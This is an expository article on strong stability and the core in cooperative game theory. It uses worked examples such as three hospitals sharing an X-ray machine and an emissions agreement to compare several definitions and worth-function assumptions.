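# Strong stability in cooperative games: when a coalition can keep its members from breaking away

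## Coalitions and payoffs that can be shared

Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies what people, firms or states can gain by working together and how they can share the gain. One of its central problems is stability, because members who dislike how the joint payoff is divided may leave, alone or together. A coalition is strongly stable if its members can divide their joint payoff so that no member or group of members could earn more by leaving. Game theorists often express this condition through the core, which is the set of all such divisions. A coalition is strongly stable when the core of the game among its members contains at least one division.

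### Players, agreements and worth

The players are the parties to the situation, and N is the set of all players. A coalition is any non-empty group of players, including a single player or N itself, called the grand coalition. Three players can form 7 coalitions and ten can form 1,023, since the number roughly doubles with each new player.

Players in a cooperative game can make binding agreements, so they need not fear that a partner will take the money and then fail to deliver. Players in a noncooperative game cannot make such agreements, though they may still cooperate when doing so benefits each of them (Strass 2026, *Cooperative Games*). With binding agreements, the players still have to choose which one to sign, and some of them may prefer a different agreement among themselves.

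The worth function, v, assigns each coalition T a number, v(T), which is the total payoff its members can secure by acting on their own. The empty coalition has a worth of zero. Many texts call v the characteristic function, and *Stability in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) uses "surplus", "value" and "worth" interchangeably for v(T).

Endriss illustrates the idea with an oil network in which each of five players owns one pipeline. The worth of a coalition is the amount of oil it can pump through the pipes it owns. Players 1 and 2 own consecutive pipes on one route and can pump 2 units. Players 4 and 5 own another route and can pump 3. Player 3 owns a connecting pipe that carries nothing by itself, but with it all five players together can pump 7 units, 2 more than the separate routes carry. The worth function shows that the connecting pipe is useful but doesn't determine what player 3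 should receive for it.

### When payoffs are transferable

A single number can describe what a coalition can achieve only if its members can split the total however they like without changing it. This assumption, called transferable payoffs, means that a unit passed from one member to another is worth the same to both. Without it, a coalition's possibilities form a set of payoff lists, each with one entry per member. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* starts from this general case and treats transferable payoffs as an important special case.

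Ray makes the requirement precise with the example of a local public good, such as a park that everyone in a district can use. Suppose that each resident's utility is the money they keep plus a personal benefit from the park. If one resident pays another a dollar, the payer's utility falls by one and the recipient's rises by one, so the total stays the same. The residents can therefore choose the park that yields the largest total utility and negotiate separately over who pays for it.

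The calculation changes if the value of a dollar depends on how many dollars a person already has. Suppose two people each have utility equal to the square root of their wealth, and one has $100 while the other has $10,000. Their utilities are 10 and 100. If the richer person gives the poorer one $21, the poorer person's utility rises to 11 and the richer person's falls to about 99.9. The transfer raises total utility by almost 0.9, so the two have no fixed sum of utility to divide, and utility is not transferable even though cash is.

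In *On Market Games*, Shapley and Shubik (1968) describe the assumption as the availability of an ideal money "free from income effects or transfer costs". An income effect occurs when a person's wealth changes what they want or are willing to pay. Transfer costs, such as taxes and fees, reduce the amount the recipient gets.

Transferability is a fair approximation when organisations bargain over money, the sums are modest beside their budgets, and payments between them are lawful and cheap. It is a poor approximation when the parties differ greatly in wealth and the stakes are large for some of them. It also fails when money cannot replace the benefit or the law forbids compensation. Two agreements with the same total are then not interchangeable, because the members cannot use payments among themselves to turn one into the other.

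Economists raised this objection early. Shubik (1992), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls that critics spoke of a magic "utility pill" with the same constant value to every trader, and that the prevailing view in the 1950s was that the assumption made cooperative game theory almost useless for economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field, had adopted the assumption because it simplified the calculations, and Shubik stresses that it was not logically necessary. The objection is stronger against a model of a whole economy, where rich and poor trade everything they own, than against a model of a few institutions sharing a bill.

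### Three hospitals and an X-ray machine

The running example is a bill of that kind. Three hospitals in the same city each need an X-ray machine. A standard machine costs $5 million and can serve up to two hospitals, while a larger one costs $9 million and can serve all three. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*, describe the example in terms of costs. Strass converts the costs into savings, which are easier to describe as payoffs.

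The worth of a group is the amount its members save compared with each buying a standard machine alone. A hospital that acts by itself pays $5 million and saves nothing. Two hospitals can share one standard machine for $5 million instead of paying $10 million separately, so they save $5 million. Three hospitals would pay $15 million separately. Two standard machines would meet their needs for $10 million, but the larger machine does so for $9 million, so the most they can save together is $6 million.

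| Group | Cost if each buys alone ($m) | Lowest joint cost ($m) | Worth: amount saved ($m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One hospital | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Any two hospitals | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All three hospitals | 15 | 9 | 6 |

How the hospitals divide the savings determines what each one pays. The three hospitals have identical needs and alternatives, so the equal division (2, 2, 2) looks natural. Each hospital would then save $2 million, paying $3 million towards the larger machine instead of the $5 million it would have paid alone.

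Any two of the hospitals can do better by leaving and sharing a standard machine. Together they would save $5 million, or $2.5 million each, compared with the $4 million they receive under the equal division. The remaining hospital would have to buy its own machine and would save nothing.

If two hospitals leave, they gain $1 million between them, but the third loses $2 million and total spending rises from $9 million to $10 million. Any two of the hospitals could gain this way, so an equal division of the $6 million cannot keep all three in the coalition. One of the infinitely many unequal divisions still might.

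### The game inside one coalition

Strong stability is a property of a particular coalition, S, which need not contain every player. To examine S, we restrict the game to its members by dropping every group that includes an outsider. S and every group inside it keep their original worths. Shapley and Shubik call this restricted game a subgame.

In the hospital game restricted to hospitals 1 and 2, each hospital alone has a worth of 0 and the pair has a worth of 5. If they take $2.5 million each, neither can gain by leaving, since each would save nothing alone. The same is true of any split that gives neither a negative amount. The pair is therefore strongly stable, whether or not the coalition of all three hospitals is.

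This result covers only departures by groups within the pair. Hospital 3 could propose sharing a machine with hospital 1 instead, with $3 million of the savings going to hospital 1 and $2 million to itself. Both would gain, since hospital 1 now gets $2.5 million and hospital 3 gets nothing. The restricted game excludes this offer because hospital 3 is outside the pair. A strongly stable coalition can therefore keep its members from leaving alone or with each other, but an outsider may still be able to persuade one of them to leave.

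A large coalition can also be strongly stable when some of the smaller coalitions inside it are not. Shapley and Shubik show this with a four-player example. No player can earn anything alone. Any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 1, while a pair that includes player 4 earns 0. Any three players can earn 1, and all four can earn 2.

The four players can divide their 2 units equally, at one half each. Every pair then receives 1 and every trio receives 1.5, so no group gains by leaving. Without player 4, the other three have only 1 unit to divide, and at least one of them must receive a positive share. The other two then receive less than the 1 they could earn as a pair, so no division keeps the trio together. Player 4 adds 1 unit when joining all three but adds nothing when paired with any one of them, so the coalition has more to share and its members have no better alternatives outside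 it.

### Why a larger total does not settle the division

In many games, joining forces never reduces the total. A game is superadditive if, for any two coalitions A and B with no member in common, the merged coalition is worth at least as much as the two were worth separately:

v(A ∪ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

The usual argument for this property is that the two parts of a merged group can always carry on as before. The hospital game satisfies it, since two single hospitals are worth 0 + 0 apart and 5 together, while a pair and a single hospital are worth 5 + 0 apart and 6 together. When a game lists costs instead of savings, the inequality is reversed, and Bachrach and colleagues call the property subadditivity, meaning that a merger never increases the total cost.

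The argument fails when merging makes the work harder. Strass imagines two groups of programmers who use different text editors. Each group can finish its part of a job in eight hours, but the combined group might not finish in that time. Ray considers superadditivity a good assumption in many settings but warns that it may fail in matching models, where a team's output depends on its size and its members' abilities.

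When superadditivity holds, the coalition of all players earns at least as much as the players would earn in total under any coalition structure, which is a division of the players into separate coalitions. Players who cared only about the total would have no reason to stay apart, but each player cares about their own share, and superadditivity does not restrict how the total is divided.

In another of Endriss's examples, three players earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 can earn 7 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 6, players 2 and 3 can earn 5, and all three can earn 10. The division (4, 3, 3) gives these pairs 7, 7 and 6, so none of them would gain by leaving. The division (2, 4, 4) also pays out 10, but it gives players 1 and 2 only 6 when they could earn 7 as a pair. Endriss also considers the game in which all three together earn 8 instead of 10. That game is still superadditive, but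 every possible division gives some pair a reason to leave.

### Early history of the core

The idea is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described traders who keep revising their contracts until they reach a settlement that "cannot by contract or recontract be displaced" (quoted in HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture*). Von Neumann and Morgenstern built the general theory of coalitions in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), though their own solution, the stable set, was different and more complicated. Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the core. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, wrote that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used it and that Donald Gillies first defined it explicitly. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds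 it both in Gillies's 1953 thesis and in a 1952 paper by Lloyd Shapley. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley, in 1955, was the first to define it as a solution, meaning an answer in its own right to which outcomes to expect. Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, quotes a later paper by Aumann that traces this step to lectures Shapley gave at Princeton in the autumn of 1953. Much of the dispute is about whether to credit the person who described the set or the person who proposed it as a solution. Shubik, who was a student at Princeton with both men, believes that Shapley chose the name. Shubik noticed the link to Edgeworth, and in 1959 he published a proof, for a market with transferable payoffs, that the core shrinks toward the competitive price as the number of traders grows.

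## The definition of strong stability and the conditions it imposes

Take a coalition S and a division x, which lists one payoff for each member of S. For any group T inside S, x(T) is the sum of the payoffs to the members of T. The coalition is strongly stable if at least one division meets both of these conditions:

- x(S) = v(S)
- x(T) ≥ v(T) for every group T inside S

The first condition means that the members share exactly what the coalition earns. The second means that no group of members receives less than it could earn by itself. A group T blocks a division when v(T) is greater than x(T). A division that meets both conditions is stable.

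A coalition is strongly stable only if a single division satisfies every group at the same time, so finding a different division for each pair is not enough. In the hospital game, any two hospitals can save $5 million and all three can save $6 million. The division (2.5, 2.5, 1), in millions of dollars, gives hospitals 1 and 2 all they could save as a pair, but it gives hospitals 1 and 3 only $3.5 million. Moving $1.5 million from hospital 2 to hospital 3 satisfies hospitals 1 and 3 but leaves hospitals 1 and 2 with $3.5 million.

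Comparing totals is enough because payoffs are transferable. Suppose a group receives 4 but could earn 5 on its own. Its members can leave, keep what they had and share the extra unit, so all of them gain. If the group already receives 5 or more, it cannot split the 5 it would earn alone so that every member is better off.

A group that could earn on its own exactly what it now receives does not block, so under the definition, members stay when leaving would bring no gain. Even a split that gives one of two hospitals the entire $5 million saving therefore counts as stable.

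### Individual, group and coalitional rationality

*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) splits the definition into three levels, each with fewer acceptable divisions than the last. A game from *Stability and Allocation in a Three-player Game* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) provides a numerical example of all three.

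| Group | Worth |
|---|---:|
| Any player alone | 1 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 5 |
| All three players | 7 |

Individual rationality means that every member gets at least what they could earn alone. It rules out (4.5, 2, 0.5), because player 3 could leave and earn 1. Meeting this condition for all three players takes 3 of the 7 units, and the other 4 can be divided among them in any way. A coalition can meet the condition whenever its worth is at least the sum of what its members could each earn alone.

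Group rationality, or efficiency, means that the payoffs add up exactly to the coalition's worth. If the worth is 7, this rules out (3, 2.5, 1), which adds up to 6.5 and leaves half a unit that could have made everyone better off. It also rules out (3, 3, 2), because the players do not have 8 units to share.

Coalitional rationality means that every group gets at least its worth, the amount it could earn on its own. The division (2, 2, 3) distributes all 7 units and gives each player more than 1, but it fails this condition because players 1 and 2 receive 4 and could earn 5 together. The division (3, 2.5, 1.5) gives the three pairs 5.5, 4.5 and 4, which is at least each pair's worth. This division meets all three conditions, so the coalition of all three players is strongly stable.

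Coalitional rationality implies individual rationality, because x(T) ≥ v(T) must hold for every group T, including groups of one. The converse is false, as (2, 2, 3) shows. In a coalition of ten members, 10 of the inequalities concern single members and 1,012 concern groups of two to nine, so checking each member separately leaves most of the inequalities untested.

Coalitional rationality also includes half of group rationality. When T is the whole coalition S, it requires x(S) ≥ v(S), so group rationality adds only that the members cannot share more than v(S). Mareš (1978), in *General Coalition-Games*, writes the core in this form, with one upper limit on the total payoff and a lower limit on the payoff to every group.

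The term "group rationality" has two meanings in the literature. In 1961, Aumann called a list of payoffs group rational if no other attainable list gives every player more. With transferable payoffs, this means paying out exactly v(S), because the players could share any unpaid amount. Other authors use the term for what this report calls coalitional rationality. The division (2, 2, 3) is group rational in the first sense but not in the second, so readers have to check which condition an author means.

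### The most a member can receive

The definition sets only minimum payoffs, but together with the fixed total they imply a maximum. Write S∖{i} for the coalition without member i. Since the payoffs add up to v(S), member i receives whatever the others do not:

x_i = v(S) − x(S∖{i}).

The others are themselves a group inside S, so they must receive at least v(S∖{i}). It follows that

x_i ≤ v(S) − v(S∖{i}).

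A member of a strongly stable coalition can therefore receive no more than what they add to the coalition's worth. If a member demanded more, the others would do better without them.

In the game from Wu and colleagues, player 3 can receive at most 7 − 5 = 2, while players 1 and 2 can each receive at most 7 − 3 = 4. Each player must also receive at least 1, so the range is 1 to 4 for players 1 and 2 and 1 to 2 for player 3. Any division of the 7 units within these ranges is stable. Each pair in a coalition of three leaves out exactly one member, so setting a maximum for each member is equivalent to setting a minimum for each pair.

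Larger coalitions contain groups that the limits on single members do not cover. The same argument gives limits for any group T, where S∖T is the rest of the coalition:

v(T) ≤ x(T) ≤ v(S) − v(S∖T).

In Endriss's oil network, player 3's connecting pipe adds 2 units to the 5 that the other four owners can pump. The maximum for player 3 is therefore 2 units, and a stable division can give player 3 anything from 0 to 2.

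The maximum rules out unequal divisions among the three hospitals as well as the equal one. Any two hospitals can save $5 million and all three can save $6 million, so each hospital adds $1 million and can receive no more than that. Together they could receive at most $3 million, but they have $6 million to share. No division is therefore stable, and the coalition of three is not strongly stable. Yang (2023), in *Partition-based Stability of Coalitional Games*, uses a game with the same worths to show that a coalition can have the highest total of any arrangement and still have an empty core.

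Endriss's game with pairs worth 7, 6 and 5 works the same way. When all three players together earn 10, their maximum payoffs are 5, 4 and 3, which allows a stable division such as (4, 3, 3). When they earn 8, the maximums fall to 3, 2 and 1. These add up to only 6, so the players cannot distribute all 8 units without giving someone more than their maximum.

### The core of the restricted game

Aumann and Dreze, in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, write v|S for the game restricted to the members of S. In this game, the members divide v(S), and only groups inside S can block. A division x is therefore in the core of v|S exactly when x(S) = v(S) and x(T) ≥ v(T) for every T inside S.

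The two conditions for strong stability are the same as those that define the core of v|S, the game restricted to the members of S. So S is strongly stable if and only if that core is non-empty. Every theorem about when a core is non-empty, including the standard one based on balanced collections of groups, therefore applies to any coalition once the game is restricted to its members.

Early work on bargaining places the same conditions on payoff configurations. A payoff configuration lists every player's payoff together with the coalition structure, and each coalition in the structure pays its members exactly its own worth. Davis and Maschler's *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games* calls a configuration individually rational if no player gets less than they could earn alone. A configuration is coalitionally rational if no group inside any one of the coalitions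 gets less than the group's worth. Mareš's *Stability of Coalition Structures and Imputations in Coalition-Games* (1974) calls such a configuration "rational" and cites Aumann and Maschler's *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games* (1964) for the idea.

A configuration is coalitionally rational exactly when every coalition in it has a stable division. A strongly stable coalition S can always be part of such a configuration, in which S uses its stable division and each outsider stays alone with their own worth. A one-player coalition always has a stable division because it contains no smaller group that could leave. Conversely, any coalition in a coalitionally rational configuration has a stable division and is therefore strongly stable. Mareš calls such a coalition "effective".

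### Blocking by groups that include outsiders

None of these conditions rules out a deal with an outsider, such as hospital 3's offer to hospital 1. In his 1978 paper and in *Sufficient Conditions for the Solution Existence in General Coalition Games* (1985), Mareš reserves the term "strongly stable" for a stricter condition that covers such deals. With transferable payoffs, a list of payoffs to all players is strongly stable in this sense if it meets two requirements:

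- some coalition structure can pay it, so that x(K) = v(K) for every coalition K in the structure
- x(L) ≥ v(L) for every coalition L, including those that mix members of different coalitions

A coalition structure is strongly stable if its coalitions can achieve such a list of payoffs. Mareš thus defines strong stability for the whole structure, and a single coalition is strongly stable only if it belongs to a strongly stable structure.

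Two hospitals sharing a standard machine, say hospitals 1 and 2, pass the test against their own members but fail this one. Hospital 3 saves nothing alone, so hospitals 1 and 3 would block unless hospital 1 received the $5 million that they could save together. Hospitals 2 and 3 would likewise block unless hospital 2 received $5 million. Hospitals 1 and 2 would therefore need $10 million to prevent both blocks, but they have only $5 million to divide.

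Aumann and Dreze give an example in which the only division that is stable within a coalition gives some members a reason to make a deal with an outsider. Players 1, 2 and 3 have one vote each and player 4 has two. A coalition with at least three votes earns 1, and any other coalition earns nothing. Suppose players 2, 3 and 4 form a coalition. Player 4 could win with either partner alone, so the only stable division gives player 4 everything and the other two nothing. Players 2 and 3 can then join player 1, who also has nothing, and earn 1 with their three votes.

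Aumann and Dreze also show how to include outside offers in the worth of a group. Suppose that a group T of members recruits a set R of outsiders and pays them what they receive now. T then keeps

v(T ∪ R) − x(R).

The test replaces v(T) with the largest amount T can obtain this way or by recruiting nobody. For hospital 1, this amount is 5 instead of 0, because hospital 3 currently saves nothing and would accept any positive share. The worth of the full coalition stays at v(S), so the calculation covers offers to some of the members but not a merger between all of them and an outsider.

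Shenoy, in *On Coalition Formation*, proves that if any coalition structure meets the stricter definition, the structures that meet it are exactly those with the highest total worth. To see why, suppose a list of payoffs x meets both requirements. Then x must give each coalition in a rival structure at least its worth, so the rival structure cannot have a higher total. If the totals are equal, x must give each of the rival structure's coalitions exactly its worth, so the rival structure can also provide x.

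Mareš proves that in superadditive games, the strongly stable payoff lists are the core of the whole game. Since the three hospitals have an empty core, no arrangement of them meets the stricter definition, whether they act separately, as a pair and a single hospital, or all together.

When a game is not superadditive, the players may do best in separate coalitions. Suppose two people can each earn 1 alone but only 1 in total together. The pair has no stable way to divide that 1, but if the two stay apart and keep 1 each, they cannot block, either individually or as a pair. Yang uses this case to argue for looking beyond the coalition of all players. Mareš did not assume superadditivity for a related reason. The assumption seemed natural for players who coordinate their strategies but doubtful for other grouping problems, such as sorting data into clusters.

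Mareš proves that checking the stricter condition requires considering only blocking groups that have a stable division of their own earnings. Suppose that a group T blocks a list of payoffs x but has no stable division of v(T). Its members could keep what x gives them and share the extra amount that T could earn. Since this division isn't stable, some smaller group inside T could earn more than it receives even after the increase, so that group also blocks x. Repeating the step leads to a blocking group with a stable division, because the groups keep shrinking and a single player always has one.

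Which definition to use depends on who can make offers. The test against members suits an alliance whose contracts prevent outsiders from recruiting its members. It also works as a first check of whether a proposed coalition could hold together. It is too lenient for an open market, where anyone can approach anyone, and the stricter definition is a better guide there to which arrangements will last.

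### The three-player condition

Wu and colleagues use "strongly stable" for a pair that can withstand offers from a third player. When the worth of each group does not depend on what the others do, players 1 and 2 are strongly stable in this sense if

v(12) ≥ max(v(1), v(13) − v(3)) + max(v(2), v(23) − v(3)).

Here v(12) is the worth of players 1 and 2 together. Player 3 can earn v(3) alone and will not accept less in a new partnership, so player 3 can offer player 1 at most v(13) − v(3). Player 1's best alternative is the larger of this offer and what player 1 can earn alone. The same reasoning applies to player 2. The condition holds if the pair earns enough to match both alternatives at once.

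In the game with single players worth 1, v(13) = v(23) = 3 and v(12) = 5, player 3 can offer either of the others at most 3 − 1 = 2. This is more than the 1 they could earn alone, so the condition becomes 5 ≥ 2 + 2, which players 1 and 2 meet. Each of them must receive between 2 and 3, whereas without player 3's offers each could receive anything from 1 to 4. Player 3 earns nothing extra by narrowing this range.

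The condition doesn't account for all three players joining forces. If v(123) = 7, they can get more together than the 5 + 1 = 6 that the pair and player 3 get separately. For example, they could all gain by moving from payoffs of (2.5, 2.5, 1) to (2.8, 2.8, 1.4). All three together would therefore block, and the pair fails the definition that Mareš uses. To meet that definition, the pair must satisfy both the condition above and v(12) + v(3) ≥ v(123).

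An outsider who earns more alone is less of a threat to a pair because they can offer less to a new partner. In another example from Wu and colleagues, every pair earns 100, and players 1, 2 and 3 earn 10, 50 and 60 alone. Player 3 can offer at most 40, which is less than player 2 earns alone. Players 1 and 2 can therefore stay together if player 1 gets at least 40 and player 2 at least 50, which leaves 10 to spare. If players 1 and 2 instead earn 10 each alone and player 3 earns 20, player 3 can offer 80 to either of them. Players 1 and 2 would then need 160 to match both offers, but they earn only 100 together.

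Wu and colleagues still call the pair in this last case "stable", though not strongly stable, because it can match an offer to either member as long as the other accepts less. If player 3 offers player 1 80, player 2 can let player 1 have 80 and keep 20, which is better than earning 10 alone. Two hospitals sharing a standard machine are in the same position. Hospital 3 can offer either one up to $5 million, and its partner can match that by giving up its entire share, but the pair cannot match such offers to both hospitals at once.

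### Other uses of the term

"Strong stability" has no standard meaning, so a coalition that is strongly stable under one author's definition may not be under another's. Yang calls a coalition structure and its payoffs strongly stable when no group inside a coalition gains by splitting off and no set of whole coalitions gains by merging. Yang also defines weaker kinds of stability, but even strong stability does not rule out a beneficial deal between one member of a coalition and an outsider.

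If the larger X-ray machine costs $9 million, the three hospitals can save $6 million together, so the pair and hospital 3 gain by merging. If it costs $10 million, all three can save only $5 million, no more than the pair already saves. The pair then passes Yang's test, although hospital 3 can still approach either member separately.

| Definition | Who can upset a pair of hospitals | Result if the larger machine costs $9m | Result if it costs $10m |
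|---|---|---|---|
| Test against members only | Either hospital alone | Passes | Passes |
| Yang | Either hospital alone, or all three together | Fails | Passes |
| Wu and colleagues | Either hospital, alone or with hospital 3 | Fails | Fails |
| Mareš | Any group of hospitals | Fails | Fails |

In an earlier use of the term, Mareš (1974) treats strong stability as a special case of dynamic stability. A coalition structure is dynamically stable if bargaining can always lead back to it from any structure that replaces it, and strongly stable if nothing can replace it. In one of the paper's examples, any three of four players can earn 1 together, all four can also earn only 1, and smaller groups earn nothing. No pair or single player within a trio can gain by breaking away alone, since they would earn nothing. But the player left out can break up any trio by joining two of its members and offering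 both of them more. The trios can replace one another indefinitely, so they are dynamically stable but not strongly stable.

### Strong Nash equilibrium

Strong Nash equilibrium has a similar name but applies to games in which players choose strategies and cannot make binding agreements. Aumann introduced it in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games* (1959). A set of strategies is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group can benefit all its members by changing their strategies while the other players keep theirs. An ordinary Nash equilibrium rules out such gains only for single players.

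Camacho and colleagues compare individual rationality with Nash equilibrium and coalitional rationality with strong Nash equilibrium. The comparison is helpful because coalitional rationality extends individual rationality from departures by one player to departures by groups, just as strong Nash equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium. The conditions are not equivalent, however, since they differ in what happens after a group leaves.

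A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between them. Two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 4. Together they can earn at most 6, but a player acting alone can be sure of only 1, because the other may also stop cooperating. With worths of 1 for each player alone and 6 for the pair, the division (3, 3) is stable and the pair is strongly stable.

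The same game has no strong Nash equilibrium. When both players cooperate, either can earn 4 by stopping if the other still cooperates. When neither cooperates, both gain by switching together. When only one cooperates, that player can stop and earn 1 instead of 0.

The difference comes from the assumption about the player left behind. If that player had to go on cooperating after a departure, each player alone would be worth 4. The two worths would add up to 8, more than the 6 the pair can earn, so the pair would no longer be strongly stable.

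## Working out what each group could earn by itself

The stability test can give a wrong answer if it uses the wrong worth for a group, meaning the amount the group could earn by itself. When members share a bill, each group's worth follows from the prices of the alternatives. Worths are harder to find when a group's earnings also depend on what everyone else does after it leaves. An analyst then has to assume how the others would respond, and that assumption alone can determine whether a coalition counts as strongly stable.

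### From costs to worths

The worths in the hospital game are savings, and the same method works for any shared bill. If c(T) is the lowest cost at which group T can meet its members' needs, then

v(T) = (sum of c({i}) over the members i of T) − c(T).

Sometimes the cheapest plan is to split the work. If the larger X-ray machine cost $12 million instead of $9 million, the three hospitals would do better to buy two standard machines for a total of $10 million. Their worth, in millions of dollars, would then be 15 − 10 = 5 rather than 15 − 12 = 3.

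The test also works directly on payments. If hospital i pays y_i, it saves x_i = c({i}) − y_i. Substituting this into x(T) ≥ v(T) cancels the stand-alone costs and leaves

y(T) ≤ c(T).

A division of a bill is therefore stable when the payments exactly cover the total cost and no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. Measuring savings against last year's bills instead of stand-alone costs would change the groups' worths but not which payments are stable, because the stand-alone costs cancel.

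This method works for the hospitals as long as the price of a machine does not depend on who else is buying. If the supplier had only one machine left, the cost to a pair that left would depend on whether the third hospital bought it first, and c(T) would no longer be a single number.

### An emissions agreement

Suppose each of three countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 3 to itself, and each cut gives all three countries a benefit of 2 each. A country acting alone loses 1 by cutting, whatever the others do, so it does not cut. Two countries acting together gain 4 in total from each cut, at a cost of 3, so both cut. All three acting together gain 6 in total from each cut. If they all cut, each ends up with 6 − 3 = 3, for a total of 9.

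A country that leaves stops cutting. Its payoff is then 4 if the other two keep cutting and 0 if they both stop. *A Generalised $\lambda$-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) sets out the main assumptions about what the others will do, which game theorists label with Greek letters.

| Assumption | What the others do when T leaves | Worth of one country | Worth of two countries | Is (3, 3, 3) stable? |
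|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Alpha | Harm T as much as possible, choosing after T | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Beta | Harm T as much as possible, choosing before T | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Gamma | Split up, each doing what is best for itself | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Delta | Stay together and do what is best for their group | 4 | 2 | No |

A pair that leaves is worth 2 in every row, because both members cut, the country left behind does not, and each member gets 4 − 3 = 1. The assumptions differ only in the value they assign to a country that leaves alone. Under delta, the other two keep cutting because that earns them 1 each instead of 0, so the leaver gets 4. Each of the three countries can then claim 4, which adds up to 12, so no division of the total of 9 can satisfy all three.

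### The others do their worst

Under alpha, the worth of T is the largest total payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do. T picks its strategies first, and the others then respond in the way that hurts it most:

v(T) = max over T's strategies of (min over the others' strategies of T's total payoff).

Beta reverses the order of max and min. The others commit first and T picks its best response, so T's worth is at least as high as under alpha. Kóczy's *The Core in Normal Form Games* presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's original worth function in the beta form.

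A matching game shows how alpha and beta can differ. T earns 1 if its choice of heads or tails matches the others' choice, and 0 otherwise. If T chooses first, the others can always avoid a match, so T is worth 0. If T chooses second, it can always match, so it is worth 1. The gap disappears if both sides can choose at random, since T can then expect one half in either order. The same is true of any finite game with transferable payoffs. T cares only about its total and the others try to minimise it, so von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games applies. Aumann showed that alpha and beta can still differ when payoffs are not transferable.

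Alpha suits a cautious group that wants a guarantee. The main argument for beta comes from repeated games. Aumann proved that if players repeat a finite game forever and judge it by their long-run average payoffs, the strong Nash equilibria of the repeated game give exactly the payoffs in the beta-core, the core under beta. A group that leaves may gain at first, but the others can change their strategies in later rounds. A country that stops cutting gets 4 in the first year, but if the others then stop too, it gets 0 every year after that and its average payoff falls towards 0.

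The usual objection is that the others would often hurt themselves by carrying out the threat. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, see no reason why the others should behave in such a "bloodthirsty fashion", or why a leaving group should expect it. Their example is a market with two firms. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the total quantity sold. Acting as one, the firms would sell 6 units and earn 36 between them. If they competed, each would sell 4 units at a price of 4 and earn 16.

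Under alpha, each firm is worth 0, because its rival could put 12 units on the market and drive the price to zero. The division (1, 35) therefore counts as stable, even though the first firm could expect to earn 16 if it ended the talks. Gamma and delta give the same values when there is only one outsider. Under either, each firm is worth 16, so a stable division must give each firm between 16 and 20.

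Chakrabarti and colleagues also discuss lambda, a variant of gamma in which the leaving group commits to its strategy first and the others respond in their own interest. In the two-firm market, the first mover sells 6 units, its rival sells 3, and the first mover earns 18. Either firm can claim that much, so (18, 18) is the only stable division. When a group assumes the others will respond more favourably, it can claim more, and fewer divisions satisfy every group's claim. Some games have an empty core even under alpha, such as one in which neighbours dump garbage on each other.

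### The others split up

Under gamma, the leaving group T stays together and every outsider acts alone. The worth of T is its payoff in a Nash equilibrium in which T acts as a single player. Kóczy explains that Chander and Tulkens justified this assumption in 1997 by arguing that if the outsiders' response is not an equilibrium, one of them could gain by responding differently, so a leaving group should not count on that response lasting. *Sewage Discharging in a Line* (2023) applies gamma to river pollution, where each outsider decides on its own how much to discharge.

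Gamma never gives a group less than beta does. Under both, the group makes its best response to what the others do, but gamma uses the others' equilibrium choice, while beta uses the most harmful choice they could make.

Kóczy objects that when a game has several equilibria, gamma uses the one that is best for T, even though a worse one may follow. Kóczy also objects that gamma rules out new agreements among the outsiders, who may have good reason to cooperate. In the emissions game, for example, the two remaining countries get 1 each by cutting together and nothing by acting separately.

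### The others stay together

Delta treats the outsiders as one group that maximises its own total. This assumption fits an agreement that stays in force for the other members when one withdraws. In the emissions game, the remaining pair also has a reason to stay together, because if one of them left too, nobody would cut and that country's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Under delta, a country that leaves can reasonably expect 4.

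*A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) offers a way to challenge that expectation. Suppose country 1 leaves, so that the payoffs are (4, 1, 1). Country 2 could then abandon its agreement with country 3, which would reduce all three payoffs to 0. All three countries would then gain by reuniting and taking 3 each. Country 2 gives up 1 temporarily to get 3 later, and country 1 ends up with 3 instead of the 4 it left for.

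This argument makes gamma more plausible than it first looks, because the others may split up to bring the leaver back. But the argument depends on country 1 agreeing to return on the old terms. If country 1 waits, countries 2 and 3 can earn 1 each by cutting together again, so they may give in first.

The name "delta" can also be confusing. *A substitute for the classical Neumann--Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (2019), which deals with games played over continuous time, uses it to mean that the outsiders keep the strategies they would use in a Nash equilibrium without any agreement. Under this definition, if one of the three countries leaves alone, neither of the other two cuts, so the leaver gets 0 instead of 4.

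### Partition functions

A partition function gives the worth of a group for every way of grouping the other players, so there is no need to assume in advance how they will respond. The worth of group T is v(T; P), where P is a coalition structure that contains T. In the emissions game, country 1 alone has a worth of 4 when countries 2 and 3 form a coalition and 0 when they act separately. An ordinary worth function is the special case in which each group has the same worth in every structure that contains it.

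Gamma and delta each select one entry for T. Gamma uses the entry for when every outsider is alone, and delta uses the entry for when the outsiders form a single group. Either choice produces an ordinary worth function, so the usual stability test applies again.

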